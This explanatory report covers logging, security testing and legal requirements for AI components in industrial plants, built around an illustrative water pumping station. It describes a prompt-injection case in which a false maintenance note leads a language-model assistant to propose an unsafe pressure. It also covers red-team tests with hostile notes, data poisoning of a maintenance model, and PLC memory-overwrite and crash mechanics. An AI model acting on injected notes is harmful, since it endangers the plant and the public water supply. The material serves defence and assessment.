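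Logs also don't show why an AI component produced a particular output. The decision log shows that the assistant read the false note before it proposed 5 bar, but not that the note caused the proposal. Engineers can test whether it did on a copy of the assistant that isn't connected to the plant, for example by asking the original question 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the copy proposed 5 bar 17 times with the note and never without it, the note was very probably the cause. The test requires the exact model version, instructions and documents, so this is another reason to preserve them. The test wouldn't show how the model used the note internally.

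Logs also reveal nothing if nobody reads them. Reading the station's 5,000 daily access events would take almost seven hours at five seconds each, so the station needs a few automatic alerts for events that should almost never happen, such as a command to the PLC from an unlisted computer, a contractor's login from a new address or a gap in the record numbers. An alert on the contractor's login would have warned staff 37 minutes before the operator approved the new pressure. If a language model helps read the logs, the station has to treat all log text as untrusted input.

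Logs at the larger Polish plant recorded suspicious activity from March 2025, but the warnings led to no effective response. By July the attacker had copied the entire database of company accounts. On the day of the attack, security software detected malware altering decoy files and halted the damage on more than 100 machines.

### How quickly plants notice

Slow detection seems common. In the 2026 SANS survey, 41% of incidents were detected within 24 hours, down from 49% in 2025 according to the SANS Institute, although press reports put the 2025 figure at more than half. The 41% covers only incidents that were eventually found, so the share of all intrusions that plants detect within a day must be lower.

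The 13% of respondents who claimed full visibility were assessing themselves, and a company can't easily know what it fails to see. Budget was the most common obstacle to better detection, at 43%.

In the survey reported in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of respondents' incidents, more than any other method. Security tools at the edge of the office network found 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. Several of the survey's seven sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, so they benefit from this ranking. The 38% depends partly on how many companies own a detection platform, and it leaves out incidents that nobody found, so it isn't a detection rate for the platforms.

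Better visibility may also shorten outages. Hinton cites a survey by Honeywell, which sells security products. Among affected companies, 42% of those with stronger visibility of their equipment reported downtime of six hours or less, compared with 25% of those with weaker visibility. Companies that know their equipment well may also be better prepared in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to monitoring.

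The operators' 20% is encouraging for a small waterworks that can't afford a dedicated platform. Someone who knows the pumps may notice an odd start before any software does, but they have to report it even when there is an innocent explanation, such as a contractor on site. CERT Polska draws the same lesson from the smaller plant and wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

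## How can security be assessed without endangering the plant, and how often?

In the example of the false maintenance note, an intruder used a contractor's password, and the station discovered the weakness only after the water pressure had changed. A security assessment is meant to find such weaknesses before an intruder does. In a plant, the assessment itself can do damage, because a test message that has no effect on an office computer may freeze a controller.

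### Six kinds of assessment

People use "assessment" for several activities that find different things:

| Assessment | What people do | What it could find at the station | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every device, model, account and connection | A supplier's forgotten modem on the fault-detection computer | Whether anything on the list is weak |
| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do | That a false setpoint matters more than a late repair | Attacks nobody thought of |
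| Vulnerability assessment | Compare software and settings with known weaknesses | An outdated database program | Unpublished flaws |
| Penetration test | Try to break in, within agreed limits | A route from the office server to the historian | Routes the testers had no time or permission to try |
| AI red teaming | Try to make the AI misbehave with hostile inputs | A maintenance note that leads the assistant to propose 5 bar | Flaws in the network around the AI |
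| Model evaluation | Measure performance on data with known answers | A retrained model that no longer notices a slow sensor error | Open ports, stolen passwords and attacks absent from the test data |

A good result in one kind of assessment is weak evidence of good results in the others. A perfect accuracy score would not have revealed the open database in LogixAI, which Rockwell found through routine testing. A penetration test might show that nobody can reach the PLC from the assistant's server, even if the assistant still accepts every false note it reads as true.

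The inventory has to come first, since nobody can test a component they don't know about. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset. CISA and its partners ask plants to list their AI components and whatever relies on them. At the pumping station, this would include the planner's repair schedule, which would be wrong if the maintenance model were wrong.

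In *Walking Under the Ladder Logic*, Maesschalck, Staves and colleagues (2022) point out that the search for vulnerabilities in plants has focused on traditional categories and neglected the programs that engineers write for PLCs. They built a tool that looks for vulnerable memory in these programs. For example, the station's PLC might check that a new setpoint is between 4 and 6 bar and then store it in memory that any computer on the network can overwrite. An attacker could write 9 bar there after the check. No public database would list this flaw, because it exists only in the station's own program.

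A small waterworks can start assessing its security without hiring testers. NIST's guide describes CISA's Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, a desktop program that takes operators through questions about their security practices. The tool can't find flaws the operators don't know about, but it sends no messages to the controllers.

### Dividing the plant into zones

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, offers a method for deciding what to assess. Engineers divide the plant into *zones*, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and list the *conduits*, the connections through which zones exchange data. They then estimate the risk to each zone and give it a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Finally, the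 engineers compare the target with the level the equipment achieves and list the work needed to close any gap.

The pumping station could have seven zones (leaving out the log server for simplicity):

| Zone | Contents | Where it may open a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety system and its own pressure sensor | To supervision, to send its status |
| Control | PLC, pumps and their sensors | Nowhere. The PLC answers requests from SCADA |
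| Fault detection | The model's computer and its sensors | To supervision, to send one alarm signal |
| Supervision | SCADA, historian and checking program | To control, for readings and approved setpoints; to the assistant and the DMZ, to send copies of data |
| Assistant | The language model's server | To supervision, to write to one proposal tag |
| Industrial DMZ | Historian copy and jump host | To fault detection, during an agreed supplier session |
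| Offices | Maintenance model and planners | To the DMZ, to read the nightly copy |

There are 7 × 6 = 42 possible one-way connections between seven zones, and the station permits eight of them. Testers should confirm that those eight carry only the permitted traffic and that the other 34 are blocked. Plants often check only that the permitted connections work, because people complain when one of those fails but not when a connection that should be blocked is open.

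The method depends on a complete inventory. If the supplier's forgotten modem is missing from it, the modem won't appear as a conduit, and the known conduits could pass every test while an intruder uses the modem.

### A catalogue of attacks on AI

The zones show where an attacker might go. To identify what the attacker might do to a model, assessors can use ATLAS, which CISA and its partners recommend. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and lists techniques for each aim along with real cases and research demonstrations.

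For each technique in the catalogue, an assessment team can ask whether an attacker could use it on one of the station's components, what would happen to the water supply, and which test would reveal the weakness. For example, the team would test the maintenance model's training records for data poisoning and the assistant for prompt injection.

ATLAS doesn't include the likelihood of an attack at a given plant, and it mostly covers attacks on the AI system itself. A separate MITRE catalogue, ATT&CK for ICS, covers what attackers do to industrial controllers. The team needs both to trace an attack from a hostile note that the AI system reads to a pump that the controllers run.

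### Why a scan can stop a controller

Many vulnerability assessments begin with an *active scan*, in which a program sends messages to each device and analyzes the replies. It may try thousands of ports, the numbered entry points through which a device receives network messages.

Suppose the station's PLC runs a cycle every 50 milliseconds. Reading the sensors, running its program and setting the outputs takes 45 milliseconds, which leaves 5 to spare. The same processor takes 0.2 milliseconds to handle each network message. A scanner that sends 1,000 messages a second delivers 50 per cycle, which take 10 milliseconds to handle, so the PLC falls behind.

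*Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations* (2020) measured this kind of effect on small controllers. The researchers flooded a controller's network connection while a simple program switched an output on or off every millisecond. The output then switched late or stuck at its last value, which could leave a pump running. A flood is much heavier than a normal scan, but both affect the controller through the same mechanism.

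Slowing the scan solves the load problem. At 10 messages a second, the example PLC would spend 0.1 milliseconds per cycle on them, but trying all 65,535 ports would take 1.8 hours. Trying only the ten ports industrial equipment is most likely to use would take one second.

A slow scan can still crash a controller if one message triggers a software fault. Manufacturers may have tested their controllers only with the few kinds of message they expect them to receive. *Threat Hunt Plan Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers CIP Denial of Service*, a guide by the engineering firm 1898 & Co. to finding attacks on one family of controllers, prohibits active scanning of working controllers for this reason. The affected controllers fail when they receive a malformed message, so a badly chosen test would crash them just as the attack does.

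### Passive methods or careful active tests?

A *passive* method observes network traffic without sending any. For example, software could use the station's existing copy of the PLC's traffic to identify which devices communicate and how, without any risk of crashing the PLC.

*A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) describes tests of 28 tools on real industrial equipment, including Siemens and Allen-Bradley controllers. Ordinary scans with Nmap and OpenVAS, two widely used scanning programs, made devices fail until somebody switched them off and on again. The pumping station is several kilometres from its control room, so a crew might have to drive there to restart the PLC.

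Active tests can reveal devices that passive monitoring misses. Helms, Salazar and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* that a passive tool overlooks any device that is silent while the tool listens, and any traffic that doesn't pass the point where it listens. An intruder's dormant device could therefore stay hidden. An active scan also shows the network roughly as an attacker would see it.

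Helms and colleagues scanned 38 devices in test facilities at three US national laboratories, using both common industry scans and more invasive ones. One device developed a problem and needed a reboot. They concluded that active scanning was unlikely to harm energy systems, and recommended continuous passive monitoring and periodic active scans.

The result is less reassuring for a large plant. One failure in 38 is 2.6%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 14%. If each controller had an independent 2.6% chance of failing, a plant that scanned 50 would have about a 74% chance (1 − (37/38)⁵⁰) of at least one failure. Whether that matters depends on which controller fails and whether a crew is standing beside it.

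Active tools don't always find more than passive ones. In the 2022 tests, both the active tool Nmap and the passive tool GRASSMARLIN gave less information about a newer Siemens controller than about an older one. Tools that look up a device's known flaws rely on public databases, which can be incomplete or wrong.

A third approach reduces the number of risky messages. *Safer and Optimised Vulnerability Scanning for Operational Technology* proposes using passive monitoring to decide which active tests are still necessary. If the traffic copy already shows the PLC's model and software version, the tester does not need to query the PLC for them and might only check whether one particular service is switched on.

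At the station, I-level detail from a working PLC is rarely worth the risk of crashing it. Staff can monitor network traffic passively and continuously, read the PLC's settings from its engineering software, and run active scans only on an identical PLC on a test bench. The office server that runs the maintenance model can tolerate an ordinary scan, provided the scanner can't reach the plant from there.

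### From simulation to the working plant

CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems in stages, starting with equipment built for testing and moving to production systems only after enough trials elsewhere. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but a mistake also does more damage.

1. **Simulation.** Software imitates the pumps, pipes and PLC. The station can run thousands of bad setpoints through the checking program overnight, and a simulated burst pipe costs nothing.
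2. **Hardware test bench.** A real PLC of the same model, with the same software version, controls simulated pumps. Engineers call this arrangement hardware in the loop. Testers can scan the PLC, send malformed messages and try to break in.
3. **Limited production testing.** Testers confirm a few results on the working plant, under conditions that let them stop quickly.

Simulation is cheap and easy to scale up, but *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) finds that it reproduces hardware behaviour, communication delays and unexpected situations poorly. A simulated PLC will crash like the real one only if someone has programmed the same fault into it. A testbed of real equipment is more realistic, but it costs more, needs maintenance and usually includes only some of the plant's devices.

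A small utility doesn't have to build everything itself. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list vWaterLabs, a fully virtual water treatment system, and LICSTER, a low-cost open-source test bench made from off-the-shelf equipment. Neither matches the pumping station, but both would let staff practise before touching their own equipment. A spare PLC is more useful, and it could also replace the working one if that failed.

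The bench should show how a test affects the controller as well as what the test finds. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) offers a way to measure this effect. The researchers set a PLC's cycle to 50 milliseconds and recorded every cycle for 24 hours, first without their security software and then with it. Across 1,728,000 cycles, the average cycle took 50.04 milliseconds both times, with the same variation.

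A plant should also record the longest cycle. A single five-second freeze would leave the pumps without a working controller but raise the daily average by only about 0.003 milliseconds.

Some tests have to reach the working plant because a bench can't reproduce years of small changes to its firewalls and accounts. The station could choose a night with low demand and a full tank, put a crew beside the pumps, and test one connection at a time. Everyone involved should know the stop conditions beforehand. These are illustrative:

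| Stop the test if | Reason |
|---|---|
| A PLC cycle takes longer than 60 milliseconds | The controller is falling behind |
| The pressure leaves the range 3.8 to 4.2 bar | The test may be affecting the process |
| SCADA misses two readings in a row | Operators are losing sight of the station |
| The tank falls below 2.5 m | The town would have too little reserve if the pumps stopped |
| An alarm sounds that nobody can explain | The test may be hiding a real fault |
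| The operator on shift asks, for any reason | Operators may notice what the instruments don't |

Stopping the test means disconnecting the test computer, checking that the readings return to normal, and running the pumps by hand if they don't. The testers should not resume that night, even if the cause looks harmless.

Some tests should never be run on a working plant, including sending malformed messages to the PLC, trying to load new software onto it, and anything that touches the safety system. If a message crashes the bench PLC, it would probably crash the working one too, so the station can block that message without testing it on the working PLC.

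### An assessment plan for the station's AI components

The plan below combines model evaluation, red teaming and penetration testing. The numbers are examples that a plant would replace with its own.

| Component | Test and place | Pass criterion | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-detection model | Replay 20 recorded faults, including a slow sensor error, and four weeks of normal data on a copy | Detects at least 18 faults, including the slow error, with no more than 10 false alarms a week | Model version, test data, every output |
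| Fault-detection model | Give a tester full control of an identical computer on the bench | The tester finds no way to send a message to the PLC | List of attempts, recorded traffic |
| Maintenance model | Falsify one week of vibration data in a copy of the training records | The data check flags the change before anyone retrains the model | Original and altered files, the alert |
| Maintenance model | Try to connect from its office server to the historian | The firewall refuses every attempt | Firewall log, tester's notes |
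| Language-model assistant | Put 300 hostile or false notes in a copy of the document library, with the assistant connected to the bench PLC | No setpoint changes without approval, and no value outside the limits reaches the PLC | Notes, replies, tool calls, PLC values |
| Language-model assistant | Show operators a mixture of sound and unjustified proposals on a simulator | Operators refuse or query every unjustified proposal | Approval records, short interviews |

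Passing a test with few samples is limited evidence that a model works well. If the fault-detection model catches 18 of 20 faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A station with only 20 recorded faults can't narrow that range much, but it can add each new fault to the test set.

The 300 attempts on the assistant give a firmer result. If none succeeds, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of the same kind is below 1%. That figure doesn't cover an attacker who studies the assistant for a month and invents a new kind of attack. Testers should therefore write some notes themselves after watching how the assistant replies, instead of using only a standard list.

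The criterion for the assistant is what reaches the PLC, because the assistant will probably treat some of the false notes as true. The station should still record how often it does so, because if a new version accepts twice as many false notes, operators have to catch twice as many bad proposals.

The operators' test measures how often plant operators approve a harmful proposal, which none of the experiments described earlier did. Staff should know that these tests take place, and the plant should use the results to improve the approval screen. If operators expect punishment, they may refuse everything during the test and return to their usual habits afterwards.

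A small utility could ask its suppliers to do part of the security assessment. CISA and its partners accept proof of an AI vendor's regular security audits as an alternative to the operator's own. The utility should check that the audit covered the version it uses, and it still has to test its own connections.

### Checking that the logs captured the test

A test is also a rare chance to check the logs, because the testers know what happened. Before starting, they write down each planned action, the account and computer they will use, and the log entry they expect. Afterwards, an engineer who wasn't involved tries to reconstruct the test from the logs alone.

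Suppose the testers carried out 12 actions against the assistant. The station could require four results:

- The engineer finds all 12 actions, including those that the system refused.
- Each entry names the right account and gives a time within one second of the testers' notes.
- The hash chain matches the hash stored on the other system.
- The alert for a login outside an agreed session reaches the operator within five minutes.

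If the engineer finds only 11 of the testers' 12 attacks in the log, the log has failed the test, even if none of the 12 succeeded. The missing attack may have used a route that nobody records, and a real intruder could use the same route. The testers should also delete one entry from a copy of the log to check that the daily comparison reports the gap.

After the test, engineers should label its log entries and exclude the test period from future training data, because Ozbek and colleagues found that even 1% of mislabelled attack data ruined some detectors. They must also remove any accounts created for the test and keep the report confidential, since an attacker could use it to decide what to try first.

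### How often to check

CISA and its partners call for "regular" assessments without naming an interval. Some operators have legal minimums, which the next section covers. A simple calculation can help the others choose an interval.

Suppose flaws arise evenly over time, the station looks for them every *T* months, and each check finds any given flaw with probability *p*. A flaw appears, on average, halfway between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 months for the first one. It takes 1/*p* checks on average to find it. The first check comes after *T*/2 months, and each of the remaining 1/*p* − 1 checks adds another *T* months:

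mean exposure = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If each check finds half the flaws present, a flaw stays open for an average of 1.5 times the interval between checks. That is 18 months with yearly checks and 4.5 months with quarterly checks.

| Chance that a check finds the flaw | Yearly | Every six months | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42 months | 21 months | 10.5 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
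| 90% | 7.3 months | 3.7 months | 1.8 months |

A quick quarterly check that finds a quarter of the flaws present takes 10.5 months on average to find a given flaw. A yearly check takes 18 months if it finds half of them, but only 7.3 months if it finds 90%. Frequent checks therefore can't replace a thorough one if they become too superficial.

The formula also assumes that the station fixes each flaw as soon as the flaw is found. If a patch has to wait four months for a planned outage, the averages for *p* = 0.5 become 22 months and 8.5 months. Shortening the wait for repairs may then help more than adding checks.

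The least realistic assumption is that every check has the same chance of finding any flaw, even one that earlier checks missed. Suppose half of the station's flaws are outdated programs, which its scanner always finds, and half are errors in the PLC's program, which it never finds. The scanner finds half of all flaws, so *p* appears to be 0.5. With yearly scans, the outdated programs remain exposed for six months on average, and the PLC errors remain indefinitely. Quarterly scans would help only with the outdated programs. The station would gain more by replacing one scan a year with a review of the PLC's program.

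Different activities need different intervals. The station can compare its inventory with the traffic copy every day because the comparison is automated. SANS advises quarterly tabletop incident exercises led by engineers. A penetration test on the bench takes days of skilled work, so it might happen once a year.

### Changes that should trigger a new check

Many flaws arrive with a change to the system, so they don't arise evenly over time. A check made straight after the change has a chance *p* of finding such a flaw. Only the remaining share, 1 − *p*, has to wait for the scheduled checks, so the mean exposure becomes (1 − *p*) × *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). If *p* is 0.5, the extra check halves the mean exposure, from 18 months to 9 for yearly checks and from 4.5 to 2.25 for quarterly ones.

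Repeating the whole plan after every change would be too slow, and staff might start to hide small changes. The station can match the check to what changed:

| Event | What could have gone wrong | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Someone retrains a model | It has learned to accept a fault | Replay the recorded faults and compare the model with the frozen copy |
| The station adds a connection | Two zones can now exchange forbidden traffic | Update the inventory and test the connection in both directions |
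| A vendor updates the software or model | New flaws, reset permissions or different answers | Check the signature and permissions, then repeat a sample of the hostile notes |
| The assistant gets a new source of documents | Outsiders can now put text in front of it | Plant harmless test instructions in that source |
| A component gets more authority | An old weakness can now do more harm | Repeat that component's full plan |
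| A vendor or agency publishes a flaw | Attackers know about it too | Look for the affected version in the inventory the same day |
| The crew replaces a pump or sensor | The model no longer fits the process | Recalibrate the sensors and evaluate the model |

A vendor that hosts a model can change it without telling its customers. The station could check for this by asking the model the same 20 questions every week. An engineer should compare the proposed values and the tools used, not the exact text, because language models vary their wording. A clear change in either would trigger the same checks as an announced update.

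### Do plants that test recover faster?

Few plants seem to test this way. In 2026, 14% of security leaders told SANS that they did routine technical testing, which includes searching control systems for intruders and staging safe attacks. Another 43% described their work in this area as ad hoc or missing major elements, Zorz reports. In the larger survey of practitioners, 29% tested their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them, according to Hinton.

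Of the organisations that tested yearly and had fully integrated their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, against 27% of all respondents. They were considering an attack that forced them to run the facility by hand or rebuild its control systems. The survey recorded only expectations, although Muncaster writes that the 46% "can" recover this fast.

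The difference between the groups may be slightly larger than it looks, because the 27% includes the organisations that test. The better-prepared group is at most 16% of respondents, the share that had fully integrated their planning. If it were 16%, about 23% of the others would have expected recovery within a day. The group would then have about 111 members, and chance could move its 46% by about nine points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

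The survey result may have other explanations. Expected recovery times can be badly wrong, and Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, which sells backup software, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Regular exercises might make staff more confident without making them faster, especially if the exercises are easy. Exercises could also make staff less confident by revealing problems, in which case the survey would understate the benefit.

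The organisations also chose whether to test. Those that did may have bigger budgets, newer equipment, more spare parts or simpler plants, all of which speed up recovery without any testing. A plant that can restart easily can also stop for a test with less disruption, so fast recovery might lead to testing instead of the reverse. The survey can't separate these effects.

A company with many similar sites could test whether yearly recovery tests make rebuilds faster. It might randomly choose 20 of its 40 pumping stations to begin the tests, then time the same rebuild at all 40 after two years. Random selection would tend to even out differences in budget or equipment between the two groups, and the company could compare measured times instead of relying on managers' expectations.

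A single station can at least measure its recovery time instead of estimating it. SANS notes that a full recovery is nearly impossible to practise during production but feasible in a maintenance window. Muncaster reports that SANS also recommends including the operators who would run the plant by hand. The station's crew could wipe the spare PLC, reload its program from backup and connect the PLC to one pump. If the plan allows one hour and the work takes three, the town's stored water has to last three hours.

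## Which laws and standards require logs and assessments?

A plant can choose how often to rehearse a recovery or test its AI components, unless a law sets a minimum. Authorities can enforce laws with orders and fines. Standards such as IEC 62443 bind a plant only when a law, regulator or contract requires them, though independent bodies can certify products against them. Guidance, such as the joint document on AI in OT by CISA and its partners, is voluntary.

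The main binding rules differ widely:

| Binding rule | Who has to comply | Logs | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Automatic, kept for at least six months | By the supplier, before the system goes on the market |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors, including drinking water | No general retention period | Procedures for checking that security measures work, without a set interval |
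| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Products must be able to record relevant activity | Regular tests, without a set interval |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery | Safety-software versions for five years, some automated decisions for one year | By an outside body for some learning safety systems |
| US grid standards CIP-007 and CIP-010 | Operators of higher-impact systems on the bulk power grid | 90 days for the most important systems | Every 15 months |
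| US Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1433 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | None | Every five years |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that supply high-impact AI | Safety documents for five years | Risk management, without a set interval |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, with extra duties for critical infrastructure | At least six months | Yearly for critical infrastructure |

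### When the EU treats plant AI as high-risk

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI systems used as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition so that a component has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

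According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that for a product to count as high-risk, its operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. This condition could exclude many small utilities, and the same product could be high-risk at one waterworks but not at its neighbour. An operator that wants to keep its designation secret can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

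The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. It excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The distinction is very fine for AI that detects anomalies in power-grid data, which is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. Many products both flag anomalies and support such decisions.

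Under recital 55 of the EU AI Act, software used solely for cybersecurity isn't a safety component. The Commission's example is AI that monitors a grid's network traffic and alerts security staff but operates independently of the systems that control the grid. A product that could also shut down a pump would be harder to exempt.

These interpretations could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns that its examples, which it drafted before the new definition became law, are not exhaustive.

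### What the AI Act requires

The duties for AI in critical infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as pressure equipment, apply from August 2, 2028.

The postponement left the wording of the four articles most relevant to plants unchanged:

| Article | Duty | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
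| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | An AI pressure sensor records its readings and faults |
| 15 | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure | The supplier protects the sensor's model against data poisoning and misleading inputs |
| 19 | The supplier keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | The supplier keeps the logs on its cloud service |
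| 26 | The user keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system and monitors it | The waterworks keeps the logs on its own server |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation, but it doesn't list the fields that a plant's logs must contain. An entry without the model version might comply under a lenient reading, but engineers would struggle to reproduce the system's decision.

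Technical standards should eventually make this more precise. A supplier that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

Article 15 lists several attacks on AI, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hostile maintenance note seems to fit the second description. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15.

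Six months is a short time to keep logs. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, a six-month limit would have erased the records of the first months of suspicious activity before the day of the attack. A 90-day limit would also have erased any record of the account database theft.

The European Parliament and Council exempt systems already in use unless their design changes significantly after the deadline. The exemption also covers new units of an unchanged model if the first unit was on the EU market before the deadline, so a private water company could install an AI component in 2029 that never had to meet these duties. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which could affect town-owned waterworks.

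### Other EU rules on operators, products and machines

The NIS2 Directive governs the operator's overall security, whether or not it uses AI. It generally covers companies in listed sectors with at least 50 staff or with both turnover and assets above €10 million. It also covers designated critical entities of any size. Article 21 requires risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supplier security, access control and procedures for assessing whether these measures work. It sets no interval for penetration tests and no period for keeping logs.

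NIS2 requires operators to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. Without central logs, staff would find it hard to assess the incident's severity and impact within 72 hours.

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU state turns it into national law and can add to it. Germany, for example, requires operators of critical installations to run systems that detect attacks and to prove their compliance every three years.

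The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make connected products. From December 11, 2027, new products must be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, though users may turn off this recording. Manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years.

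One part of that law has applied since September 11, 2026. Makers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. If someone exploited a flaw like the one in LogixAI today, its maker would have this duty for products on the EU market. An operator that waited for a public notice might hear about the flaw much later.

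The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027 and has the longest retention periods of the four EU laws. Machinery must be able to keep a record of interventions and of each new version of its safety software for five years after the upload. If a machine's behaviour can change through learning, its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. An outside body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning.

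These rules would matter to the pumping station if it bought a pump with a built-in safety function that learns. The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for such machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

### Power, water and AI rules in the United States

The most detailed US rules cover the bulk power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and federal regulators approve them. Operators rate their systems as high, medium or low impact based on how much harm a failure could do to the grid.

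CIP-007-6, the standard on system security, requires operators of high- and medium-impact systems to log successful logins, failed attempts and detected malicious code, as far as the equipment allows. They must keep the logs of high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres for at least 90 days where technically feasible. For high-impact systems, they must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days.

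CIP-010-4 covers configuration changes and requires a vulnerability assessment of high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months. This assessment can be active or on paper, so an operator can comply without sending any messages to a controller. High-impact systems also need an active assessment every 36 months where feasible, either on a test system or in production with measures to limit harm. New equipment, which could include a server for an AI component, generally needs an active assessment before it joins a high-impact system.

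According to the formula in the previous section, a flaw stays open for an average of 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 months if checks happen every 15 months and each check finds half the flaws present. With checks every five years, the interval for water systems, the average is 7.5 years.

Neither CIP standard has specific rules for AI. An operator could record every login to a model's server and comply with CIP-007 without recording any of the model's decisions.

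Federal law is much less demanding for water. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including those of their computers and automated systems. They have to review the assessment at least every five years, certify this to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and then update their emergency plan within six months. The section doesn't require a penetration test or any logs.

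A 2022 federal law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but leaves CISA to define in a separate rule who must report and what they must report.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers critical infrastructure facilities that a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls in whole or in part. The operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The law sets no retention period for logs and no interval for tests, and the operator may develop the policy after the system is in use.

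NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST published a preliminary draft on applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI in December 2025, and in 2026 it began work on a version of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. Montana's law refers to the latest version of the AI Risk Management Framework, so NIST's guidance may influence what counts as a reasonable policy there.

### South Korea and China

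South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes energy supply and the production of drinking water. Businesses that supply high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, explain its results as far as technically possible and document their safety measures. An enforcement decree requires them to keep these documents for five years. The documents describe the measures a business took, so they can't replace a log of each decision.

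China's rules are older and apply to networks whether or not they use AI. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant logs for at least six months. Operators of critical information infrastructure must also assess their security risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside firm, and report the results to the authorities.

### What the standards add

IEC 62443 describes what a log in an industrial control system should contain. Part 3-3 of the series lists the kinds of events a system must be able to record, including access, request errors, configuration changes, backups and possible attempts to explore the network. Each entry needs a time, source, category, type, event number and result. Some requirements depend on the zone's security level:

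| Security level | Logging ability that the level adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record events, provide enough storage, and keep essential functions running if logging fails |
| 2 | Timestamp the entries and protect the log from unauthorised changes and deletion |
| 3 | Combine entries from the whole system, synchronise clocks, and warn before storage is full |
| 4 | Store logs on media that allow each entry to be written only once |

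Level 2 would support much of the investigation described earlier. Level 3 would make it easier, because staff wouldn't have to collect each log separately or correct for the PLC's slow clock. The standard sets no universal retention period, so a purchasing contract should specify one. Part 4-1 of the series requires suppliers to test their products, including by penetration testing.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) covers AI more directly in its technical specification TS 104 223, a baseline for AI security. The specification requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. It also recommends analysing the logs for drift, poisoning and other unexpected behaviour. Developers must test a model's security before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. ETSI has since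 turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, but following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

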